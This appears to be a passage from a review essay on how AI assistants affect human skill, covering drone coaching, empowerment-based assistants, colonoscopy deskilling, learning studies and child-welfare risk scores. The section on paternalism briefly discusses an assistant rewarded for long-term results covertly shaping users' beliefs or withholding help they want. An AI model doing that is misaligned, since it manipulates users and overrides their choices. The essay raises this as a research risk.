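They also prove that rewarding skill can stand in for the Value of Independence. If, at every skill level, one coach is at least as likely as another to raise a learner's skill, its learners will do at least as well alone, provided that more skill never makes solo flying worse. The proof assumes that skill never falls, so it doesn't cover deskilling.

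With real people, the coach can't observe skill directly, so it estimates it at each gate from the time the learner takes to get there. After every three coached laps, it tests her with an unaided one.

Thirty-three people, most of whom had never flown a drone, tried a simulated figure-of-eight course with twelve gates. They steered while the computer controlled speed and height. Each flew two laps alone, then up to 15 laps with one of three coaches, then two more laps alone. One comparison coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the other corrected the learner only as much as needed to keep the flight safe and on course.

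| Coach | Average change in lap time | Average change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on learners' skill | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest corrections | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

These p-values come from comparing each group with its own earlier laps, so they show that people improved with the new coach, but not that it was better than the others. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, every difference favoured their coach, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. With eleven people in each group, those differences could plausibly be due to chance.

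Nobody in the drone study practised alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the coach and how much from 40 minutes of flying. The distinction matters because solo practice gave the largest gain in lap time in the racing study by Srivastava and colleagues.

### More options or more ability

An older line of research tries to help people without working out what they want. Its measure is empowerment, which is roughly how much a person can change what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define a person's empowerment in state $s$ as

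$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T\mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s).$$

Here $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of her actions, $S_T$ is the state she ends up in, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about that state from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If each sequence of actions can lead to only one state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

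Du and colleagues add this quantity to the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In one illustration, a robot can open four doors for someone. One door is too small for her and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens only two doors, which lead to different places.

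A robot that increases a person's empowerment is attractive for value alignment because it doesn't have to guess her goal, so it can't guess wrong. In a simulation, Du and colleagues trapped a person in the middle of a grid between heavy blocks that only a robot could move. When the robot chose between two possible goals and one was correct, she always reached her goal, in an average of 2.57 steps. When neither was correct, she reached it only 55% of the time. Sometimes the robot put a block on her goal, and she then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further clue about where she wanted to go. When the robot instead increased her empowerment, she always reached her goal, but needed 4.8 steps on average.

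Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Their assistant should write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. To train it, they take programs that people have already written, pick a starting point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the next words are. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which

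$$\hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ words} \mid \text{text so far}) > 2^{-\eta},$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for the whole stretch and $\eta$ is a threshold the researchers choose. If the limit is one half and each word has a probability of 0.9, the assistant writes six words, because the probability of seven falls to 0.48. If the fourth word has a probability of only 0.3, it stops after three.

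In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also report that their training method raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192%, compared with ordinary training on examples.

Dividing the work this way keeps the programmer practising decisions while she gives up routine typing, which may be a good exchange. But the language model determines what counts as routine. If most letters of complaint begin "I would be grateful if", an assistant built this way would tend to write those words for the tenant. She might have opened with a demand instead, but she would first have to notice that the assistant had made the choice for her. When a user's preference is unusual and the common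 choice looks obvious, she can easily miss that the two differ.

None of these measures shows what happens when the user no longer has the assistant. Suppose the tenant can write 16 usefully different letters with her app and two without it. Her empowerment, the base-2 logarithm of the number of letters, is 4 bits with the app and 1 bit without it. Five years later, a better app lets her write 32, but alone she can only copy out one standard letter. Her empowerment without the app has fallen to 0 bits, but her empowerment with it has risen to 5, so the change is an improvement by the measure of an assistant that maximises empowerment with the app.

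Some help lasts after the robot has gone. If it has moved a block out of a corridor, the corridor stays clear. But the person is no better at moving blocks, and she will need the robot again when another block falls. Developers could instead calculate her empowerment with all later help removed, much as the coaching game does with task reward. They would then need a realistic model of what she can do alone and how using the assistant changes it, which is much harder than counting the options open to her.

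Empowering the user leaves open what the assistant owes everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's control over what happens. In a narrow corridor, for example, a robot might clear one person's path by pushing a block into someone else's.

### When the user only wants the result

One objection to an assistant that builds its user's skill is that it can be paternalistic. The people in the driving and drone studies had signed up to practise, but other users may only want a task done. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler and a sick child wants to send a letter before her landlord's office closes. An assistant that gave her a half-finished draft and a grammar hint would be putting its plan for her above her own.

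The coaching game makes this objection hard to avoid, because its coach has a reason to give less help than the learner wants. Hidden teaching makes the objection stronger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant rewarded for long-term results might shape a user's beliefs, trust or reliance in ways she never endorsed. It might withhold information or deliberately make her sceptical, and its developer could defend this as good for her in the long run. They conclude that researchers should study the risk, which is reasonable but doesn't tell a developer what to allow.

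*Co-Alignment* (2025) tests a method in which a person and an AI system adapt to each other, with software standing in for the person. A "KL budget" limits how far they can shift, where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The paper acknowledges that such a budget doesn't settle how much influence on people's thinking is appropriate. A small change in a user's behaviour could matter a great deal if it changed whom she trusts, and she might have asked for a large change, such as one in her spelling.

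Consent is a better starting point. The assistant can ask whether the user wants a finished letter or a lesson in writing one, and she can change her mind halfway through. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support people's agency, takes this approach to learning. A simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a problem and asks not to be given the answer. The assistant scores well if it supplies the background she needs and leaves the answer to her. The test avoids paternalism because the assistant is following her wishes. It doesn't cover the harder case of a user who asks for the answer every time and would later wish she hadn't.

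Letting the tenant choose the mode doesn't fully solve that problem, because on almost any given evening the finished letter will look more attractive. She might never learn Portuguese, without ever having decided not to. She could decide in advance that every fifth letter will be a lesson unless it is urgent, and the assistant would then hold her to her own plan.

This approach works only if the user knows what she has agreed to. A user who consents to Portuguese lessons hasn't consented to a hidden attempt to make her distrust the app, and an assistant that is holding back an answer should tell her so. When a driver shares control with a machine, the driver should be able to see when the machine has reduced its help, for safety as well as respect.

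A user's consent to relying on an assistant carries less weight when other people bear the consequences. A tenant can reasonably decide to rely on an assistant and never learn Portuguese. A pharmacist has less freedom to refuse to practise working without one, because patients depend on her judgement, and her employer may require her to do so.

### Learning the assistant's idea of the task

In the drone study, Wang and colleagues found that an expert controller trained only to succeed used headings and turns that beginners found hard to follow, so they also rewarded it for facing the gates and avoiding excessive speed and tilt. The screen showed learners the controller's command beside their own. A recorded voice corrected them when their steering differed too much from the controller's, and could encourage them when it didn't.

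That is sensible teaching for drone racing, where few people would dispute what a good lap is. It would be worrying for the teacher whose marking assistant has no measure of originality. If the assistant coached her, it would correct her whenever she gave a high mark to a clumsy essay with a real idea in it, and praise her when she marked such an essay down. After a term, she could mark essays quickly and consistently on her own, but she would overlook originality too, so she would be a poor check on the assistant.

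Coaching therefore requires better value alignment than ordinary assistance. If an assistant with the wrong target only produces marks, the teacher may still notice that they are wrong, but if it coaches her, it can change the judgement she would use to notice the errors.

The racing results show that whether coaching helps can depend heavily on how the task is defined. The researchers told participants to complete each lap as quickly as possible, and those who practised alone improved their lap times most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these participants may have concentrated on lap time and neglected other parts of good driving, such as smooth control. A racing team might agree that those parts matter, but someone who cared only about lap time would say that the coached drivers had learned to resemble an expert at the expense of speed.

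A coach can reduce this risk by showing more than one way to do the work. The racing system used five expert drives that followed different strategies, so it did not push everyone along a single line, although all five drives aimed at a fast lap. A comparable essay coach would need examples from teachers who disagree about what makes an essay good, along with their reasons, and would have to let the learner side with any of them.

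### Tests set by someone else

Measured skill may also not reflect the skill that matters. The drone coach infers skill from how long a pilot takes to pass each gate, so a pilot who rushes may look more skilled than a careful one until she crashes. This is presumably one reason the study also counted failures. The final laps used the same course as the practice laps, so they are weak evidence of how a pilot would fly a different one. The parking study's unfamiliar angle is a better test of whether people learned something general.

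Both studies tested people from a fresh start, with no assistant running, but a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, as Bainbridge saw. The person must also recognise that she should intervene. A driver who parks well alone could still fail to notice that the assistant was steering her towards the wrong space.

If a developer rewards a coach for raising a learner's scores, the coach may learn to raise them in ways that don't help the learner elsewhere. It could concentrate on the cases in the test, or teach a trick that works only in the simulator. Neither study shows that this happened, but the hospital tool relied on a similar proxy when it used cost to measure health.

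The obvious solution is to have someone other than the coach's developer set the test. A language school could ask the tenant to write an unfamiliar letter by hand a month after her last lesson. It could also show her a fluent letter that fails to give formal notice and see whether she objects. Driving tests already work this way, since instructors don't issue their own pupils' licences.

An outside examiner helps only if she has her own standard for good work. If she marks the tenant's letters for fluency because the app reports fluency, she will pass a user who has learned to leave out the clause with legal force. *HumanAgencyBench* is a different kind of outside check that tests how an assistant responds to a request for guidance. A high score shows that the assistant offered the right sort of help to a simulated student, but a real student would still have to take an exam to show that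 she had learned from it.

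## Does working with an assistant weaken the ability to work without it?

Researchers built the driving and drone coaches to make people more skilled. Most assistants aren't designed to teach, and their users practice only the parts of the work they still do themselves. Researchers measure the effect on unaided skill by taking the assistant away and testing how well people perform without it.

A poor result in such a test can have several causes. Suppose three translators each translate ten letters without their usual app, and each gets six right. Ana got nine right a year ago, before she had the app. Bruno has used the app since his first lesson, and classmates who learned without it get nine right. Carla can still translate nine correctly, but after an hour of instant translations from the app, she leaves three hard letters blank because they seem like too much work.

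Ana's problem is deskilling, Bruno's is never-skilling, and Carla still has her skill but is making less effort. The difference matters to an employer who expects them to take over from the app, because Carla may be back to normal next week, while Ana needs practice and Bruno needs lessons. An employer can't identify which problem each person has from a single test given as soon as the app is gone.

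### Experienced doctors in Poland

Much of the evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Adenomas are the most important polyps to find because they can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can help by marking suspected polyps on the live video.

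*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without it, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

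The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the earlier period and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the later one. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate. But more of them were men, which should have raised it because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%.

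Adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the paper leaves unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. It also gives no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could strongly affect what they found. If they hurried, any resulting harm would be an effect of the AI if they did so because they had come to rely on it, but not if they did so because the clinics were busier that winter. The study also had no comparison centres without AI, so it can't show how detection rates changed elsewhere between autumn and winter.

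Detection rates can also drift on their own. In *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning*, a study of 1,769 procedures at one centre, trainees found fewer adenomas as they gained experience, although the trend depended on the statistical model. The Polish doctors had finished training long before, but the example shows why a fall in detection over time is weak evidence of what caused it.

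Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors probably hadn't lost skill the way Ana had. The study counted 734 AI-assisted procedures, or about 39 per doctor. The doctors may have done others outside the study, but it would be surprising if so few undid what they had learned from more than 2,000 earlier ones. It's more plausible that they had changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the picture when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, suggest that doctors start waiting for the marks and stop searching systematically. But Troya's team recorded what people did with the software on, and nobody has shown that the habit continues when it is off.

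Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors get less practice at spotting them but can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

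The Polish data don't show doctors getting better at anything else, though that may well happen. The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), but the figures are too imprecise to rule out an increase or decrease of nearly half.

Budzyń and two of his colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. They added that trials comparing AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones exaggerate the software's benefit if doctors in the unaided group have used the AI elsewhere and got worse without it. A meta-analysis of 20 trials put that benefit at 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish doctors gained 8.1 points on their reduced rate of 22.4%, they would reach 30.5% with AI, only 2.1 points above what they had achieved alone at the start. Zhou answers that this argument is hard to support without checking whether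 the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used the software before.

### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no fall in unaided detection after the centre introduced detection software (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). They analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies, matched so that the patients compared were similar, and used a running total of each result to see whether performance was rising or falling. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved faster, including in procedures without AI. Doctors with lower rates neither improved significantly nor got worse.

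The editorial calls this reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study did not look at beginners specifically. The long follow-up, although useful, could also hide a small loss of skill caused by the AI, because doctors may improve over three years anyway and gain more from experience than they lose.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. At the start, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

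| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it had gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had begun.

The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% mostly reflects who did the work rather than a lasting gain. Some doctors with low rates performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results counted for less. If all seven had kept their first-phase share of the caseload, the final rate would have been 30.1%. The patients had also changed, and after adjustment the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03).

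A study can miss a real change, especially if its statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size) is low. By a rough calculation that treats every procedure as independent, the Norwegian trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall among experienced doctors, and about a 60% chance among less experienced doctors, who did only 476 procedures in the last phase. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that experienced doctors did not suffer a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but poor evidence about less experienced doctors.

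The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it too much to use it well. Doctors who largely ignore an assistant keep practising the skill themselves, so we can't learn much from them about what happens to doctors who rely on one.

### Could all three results be right?

The same true effect could explain both the Polish and Norwegian results, despite their apparent conflict. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12), so a true ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both. A doctor who starts at 28% would then fall by roughly two to five percentage points, which would matter to patients.

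The two teams also counted different things. The Polish researchers counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians counted polyps that doctors judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. If reliance on AI mainly makes doctors miss tiny growths, the Norwegian count would not show it. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with doctors missing mainly tiny growths. Doctors' estimates of size also vary, which adds noise to the Norwegian figures.

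Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might fade soon after doctors stop using it, which would make the Polish doctors more like Carla than Ana. The Norwegian data can't confirm this, because the result for the last phase is an average over many weeks of work, and a dip in a doctor's first dozen unaided procedures would barely have changed it.

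Okumura's results fit this explanation badly. Doctors at that centre also worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without, but they did not get worse. The Polish doctors' starting rate averaged 28.4%, high enough to place them in the group that improved in Okumura. Detection may dip in the first few months and then recover as doctors learn over three years, or something other than AI may have lowered it in Poland that winter.

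In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent. Both judgements seem right. To get better evidence, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test them all unaided on the day it is withdrawn and again a month later.

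### Pilots on autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

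Bainbridge had expected operators to lose their sense of how much to adjust and when. If Casner's result holds generally, the ability to judge a situation may fade sooner than the ability to act on it. That would make it harder to override an assistant, because a pilot who can still fly the aircraft by hand may not realise that she needs to. But the researchers had no record of how the same pilots performed before they flew automated aircraft, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' weak performance when tested.

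Later work was less reassuring about manual flying skills. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots. Budzyń and his colleagues cite this work as a sign that too much automation weakens manual skill. But long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings, so the comparison can't show whether they lacked practice because of the autopilot or because they land less often.

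### Learners who can ask for the answer

Researchers can study beginners more easily than experts, because they can decide at random who learns with an assistant. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4. Others used a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints but not solutions. A comparison group had only their books and notes.

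Students with the ordinary assistant did 48% better on the practice problems than the comparison group, which had no assistant, and those with the hint-giving version did 127% better. All three groups then took an exam without help. Students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than the comparison group, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the comparison group.

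The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who received them did no better in the exam than the comparison group, even though their practice scores had been more than twice as high. A school that judged the assistant by practice scores alone would have wrongly concluded that it improved students' mathematics.

Adults can also learn a professional skill less well when they use an assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50%, while those without the assistant averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs when checking an assistant's work.

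Programmers who let the assistant do the coding scored lowest on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain things, or questioned it about code it had written, did much better. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, though, so the more curious ones may have learned more for that reason. The study was small and gave the quiz right after the work, but its random assignment makes it better evidence on learning than surveys of how programmers feel about their skills.

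A longer experiment with chess players tested what happens when learners control how much help they get. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani followed more than 200 chess club members for three months. All received automatic tips at important moments in their games. Half, chosen at random, could also ask for help whenever they liked, including a tip that revealed the best move. Players who received only the automatic tips improved by 64%, and those who could ask for more improved by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks after training ended.

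The players who could ask for help did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. They knew this would not help them play alone, and one told the researchers that the option "won't win me games against humans later on". Strong players overused it too, and those who enjoyed chess for its own sake were only somewhat more restrained. This supports the worry that the tenant would keep choosing the finished letter over the language lesson.

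Both groups had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with players who practised alone. It does show that people can learn well or poorly from the same software, depending on who decides when it gives help.

### Support workers who kept their gains

People can also learn from using an assistant at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that was introducing an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and workers could use, change or ignore them. On average, workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

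Unexpected software outages gave the researchers a natural test of unaided work. During them, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The advantage was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the assistant had only been doing their work for them, they should have slowed to their old pace or below it.

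Several features of the job may explain why these workers learned when the mathematics students did not. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best workers, so beginners saw examples of expert replies all day. They still had to decide whether each reply suited the customer, and they could see from the customer's next message whether it had worked. A student who copies the solution to an equation gets the right answer without learning in this way.

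The outages show that a person can rely on an assistant for months and become better at the work, at least when it involves many short cases with quick feedback. But the outages were unplanned, and the data from them mainly cover speed. They don't show whether workers had become better at recognising when a standard reply would treat a customer unfairly.

### Picking up the assistant's standard

Learning from an assistant can harm people's skills as well as help them if the assistant is built to the wrong standard of good work. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One missed face can reveal a person's identity, so the task demands high recall, the share of real faces that get a box. Precision,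 the share of boxes that really contain faces, matters much less because an annotator can delete an unwanted box in two clicks.

One group worked by hand. Another had a "restrained" assistant that drew boxes only around faces it was sure of, and a third had a "zealous" assistant that drew boxes around doubtful ones too. After 24 videos over two or three weeks, everyone did another 12 without an assistant.

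| Group | Hours per video with its own method | Afterwards, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.05 | Baseline |
| Restrained assistant | 0.91 | Slower than both other groups; lower recall than the zealous group |
| Zealous assistant | 0.73 | About as fast as the group without an assistant |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if only practice mattered. The restrained assistant missed more faces, so its users had drawn more boxes by hand than the zealous assistant's users, yet they were still slower and less thorough. Xu and colleagues suspect that these users had come to accept the assistant's output as good enough and matched it when they worked alone. If so, the annotators had learned from the assistant to be sure of each box when they should have been trying to miss nobody.

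The explanation is attractive but unproven. The zealous assistant ran on tracking software that the researchers had designed for annotators, while the restrained one used software meant for fully automatic work, so its users may have picked up awkward habits unrelated to standards. The slowness came mainly from the less experienced annotators and the lower recall mainly from the veterans, which suggests more than one cause. The researchers balanced the groups by experience but did not test everyone's manual work beforehand. Some users of the zealous assistant, mostly novices, also produced poor work on difficult videos once they no longer had it.

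All the annotators had at least two months' experience, so the study neither purely tested learning nor clearly showed forgetting. It matters for value alignment because a tester with the wrong standard would miss a change in what an annotator is trying to achieve, like the examiner who marks the tenant's letters for fluency. The restrained assistant even scored higher on overall accuracy than the other assistant.

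### Giving up sooner

Carla's problem is easy to confuse with lost skill because it produces the same wrong or missing answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it separately in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, and gave everyone a button to skip a problem. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that had the solution to each problem and would supply it on request. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone.

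Participants who had used the assistant solved fewer of these in all three experiments. The last two columns, calculated from the other figures, give the share they attempted and got wrong.

| Experiment | Solved: AI / no AI | Skipped: AI / no AI | Wrong: AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

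The first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, leaving more people who were weak at calculation in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone on easy problems before introducing the assistant, and excluded nearly equal shares of the two groups. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant.

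In each experiment, skipping accounts for about half of the gap. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also think that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

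Wrong answers make up the other half of the gap, and they could come from carelessness or from missed practice. The people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake. Since people get better at fractions with practice, some of the difference may be never-skilling on a very small scale.

### Asking for hints

In the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had the assistant. Those who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints or explanations.

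This result is not enough to recommend asking for hints, because the participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Another 12% said they had not used it at all. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the people who never had an assistant, although both groups had apparently worked unaided. Something about people who ignore a free assistant probably explains the difference, and it did not show up clearly in the easy problems they had solved at the start. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual in a similar way.

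The Turkish experiment makes the recommendation more credible because the researchers decided who got hints and who could get answers. In both studies, people who received hints ended up about level with people who had practised alone. That is much better than falling behind them, but it is little evidence that an ordinary assistant that gives hints instead of answers will make its users more skilled than practising alone would. For most tasks, an assistant that reliably does so has yet to be built.

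Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the participants had recovered by the evening. Their pay was also fixed and skipping carried no penalty, whereas a pharmacist whose software has failed has much stronger reasons to persist. Other evidence suggests that some harm lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still performed worse later, and the chess players' deficit persisted for weeks. A temporary reluctance to make an effort can also lead to a lasting lack of skill, because people who give up early get less practice.

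### Beginners and experts

The evidence is strongest for never-skilling. In randomised experiments on mathematics and programming, people learning something new learned less when an assistant would do the work for them. The chess players also learned less when they could ask for the best move. The support workers show that this isn't inevitable. It is also fairly well established that people make less effort straight after losing an assistant, but only for short, unimportant tasks.

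Deskilling among experts is the most discussed effect and has the weakest evidence. Nobody has yet followed experts who relied heavily on an AI assistant for years and then tested them properly without it. A Polish study covered only three months of occasional use, and in a Norwegian trial the software gave experienced doctors no measurable help, so neither shows what years of heavy reliance would do.

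An organisation could easily take false comfort from testing the skill of its present staff. As in the plants that Bainbridge described, they may have learned the job before the automation arrived, so their results could stay good for years. Unless somebody restricts when the assistant gives answers, many of their successors will be worse at finding its faults, and some may have learned from the assistant what counts as good work.

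## Do people override well when the assistant's target is not theirs?

People who learned a job before the assistant arrived may still be able to do it, but this helps only if they override the assistant at the right times. They can err by accepting a proposal they should have rejected or rejecting one they should have accepted. Some of the best evidence comes from American child abuse and neglect hotlines. Several agencies give hotline workers a risk score that predicts something other than what the workers have to decide.

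### A score and a decision

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When a teacher or relative calls with a concern, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. She recommends whether the county should investigate, and her supervisor decides. A supervisor who doesn't want to investigate a case that scores 18 or more must go through an override procedure (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*).

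The first version of the tool predicted the chance that the county would place each child outside the home and the chance that someone would report the child again. It showed workers the highest result for any child in the report. Its developers had trained it on the county's records from 2010 to 2014, including records of families' past contact with welfare services, the courts and mental health care.

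The screener has to decide whether this report calls for an investigation now. She has heard the allegation, while the tool's predictions come from records. She also has to consider the law, the county's limited staff, and whether an investigator visited the family recently.

Even a perfect prediction of risk would not settle whether to investigate a case. Suppose a boy has a 40% chance of serious harm, and an investigation would lower it only to 38% because his family already gets all the help the county can offer. A girl has a 10% chance, which an investigation would lower to 3%. A tool that predicts risk ranks the boy first, but investigating the girl's case does more good. A tool that predicts removal from home also partly learns the habits of the caseworkers and courts who decide on removals.

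Risk is nevertheless the usual target of child welfare algorithms. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) found that the algorithms in 28 of 50 publications predicted the risk of future maltreatment.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The workers knew that the tool's predictions did not match their own aims, and the tool was still a source of tension five years after its introduction. How much they relied on it also depended on what they knew about a case, what they thought the tool could do, and pressure from their organisation. They were better placed than the doctors who used the hospital's cost-based score because they could at least see the mismatch, though that doesn't guarantee they corrected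 for it well.

### Wrong scores by accident

For a time, a software fault made the tool show hotline workers some wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in a family's records, so the tool calculated its predictions from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Giving workers false scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to see whether workers would follow wrong scores.

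The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which workers had a real choice. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but it chose different kinds of reports. Among cases that a correct score would have flagged for "mandatory" investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so workers did take notice of the tool.

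They also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the investigated reports in the first group and 15% of those in the second. The workers had apparently picked out many families who needed help even though the displayed score was too low.

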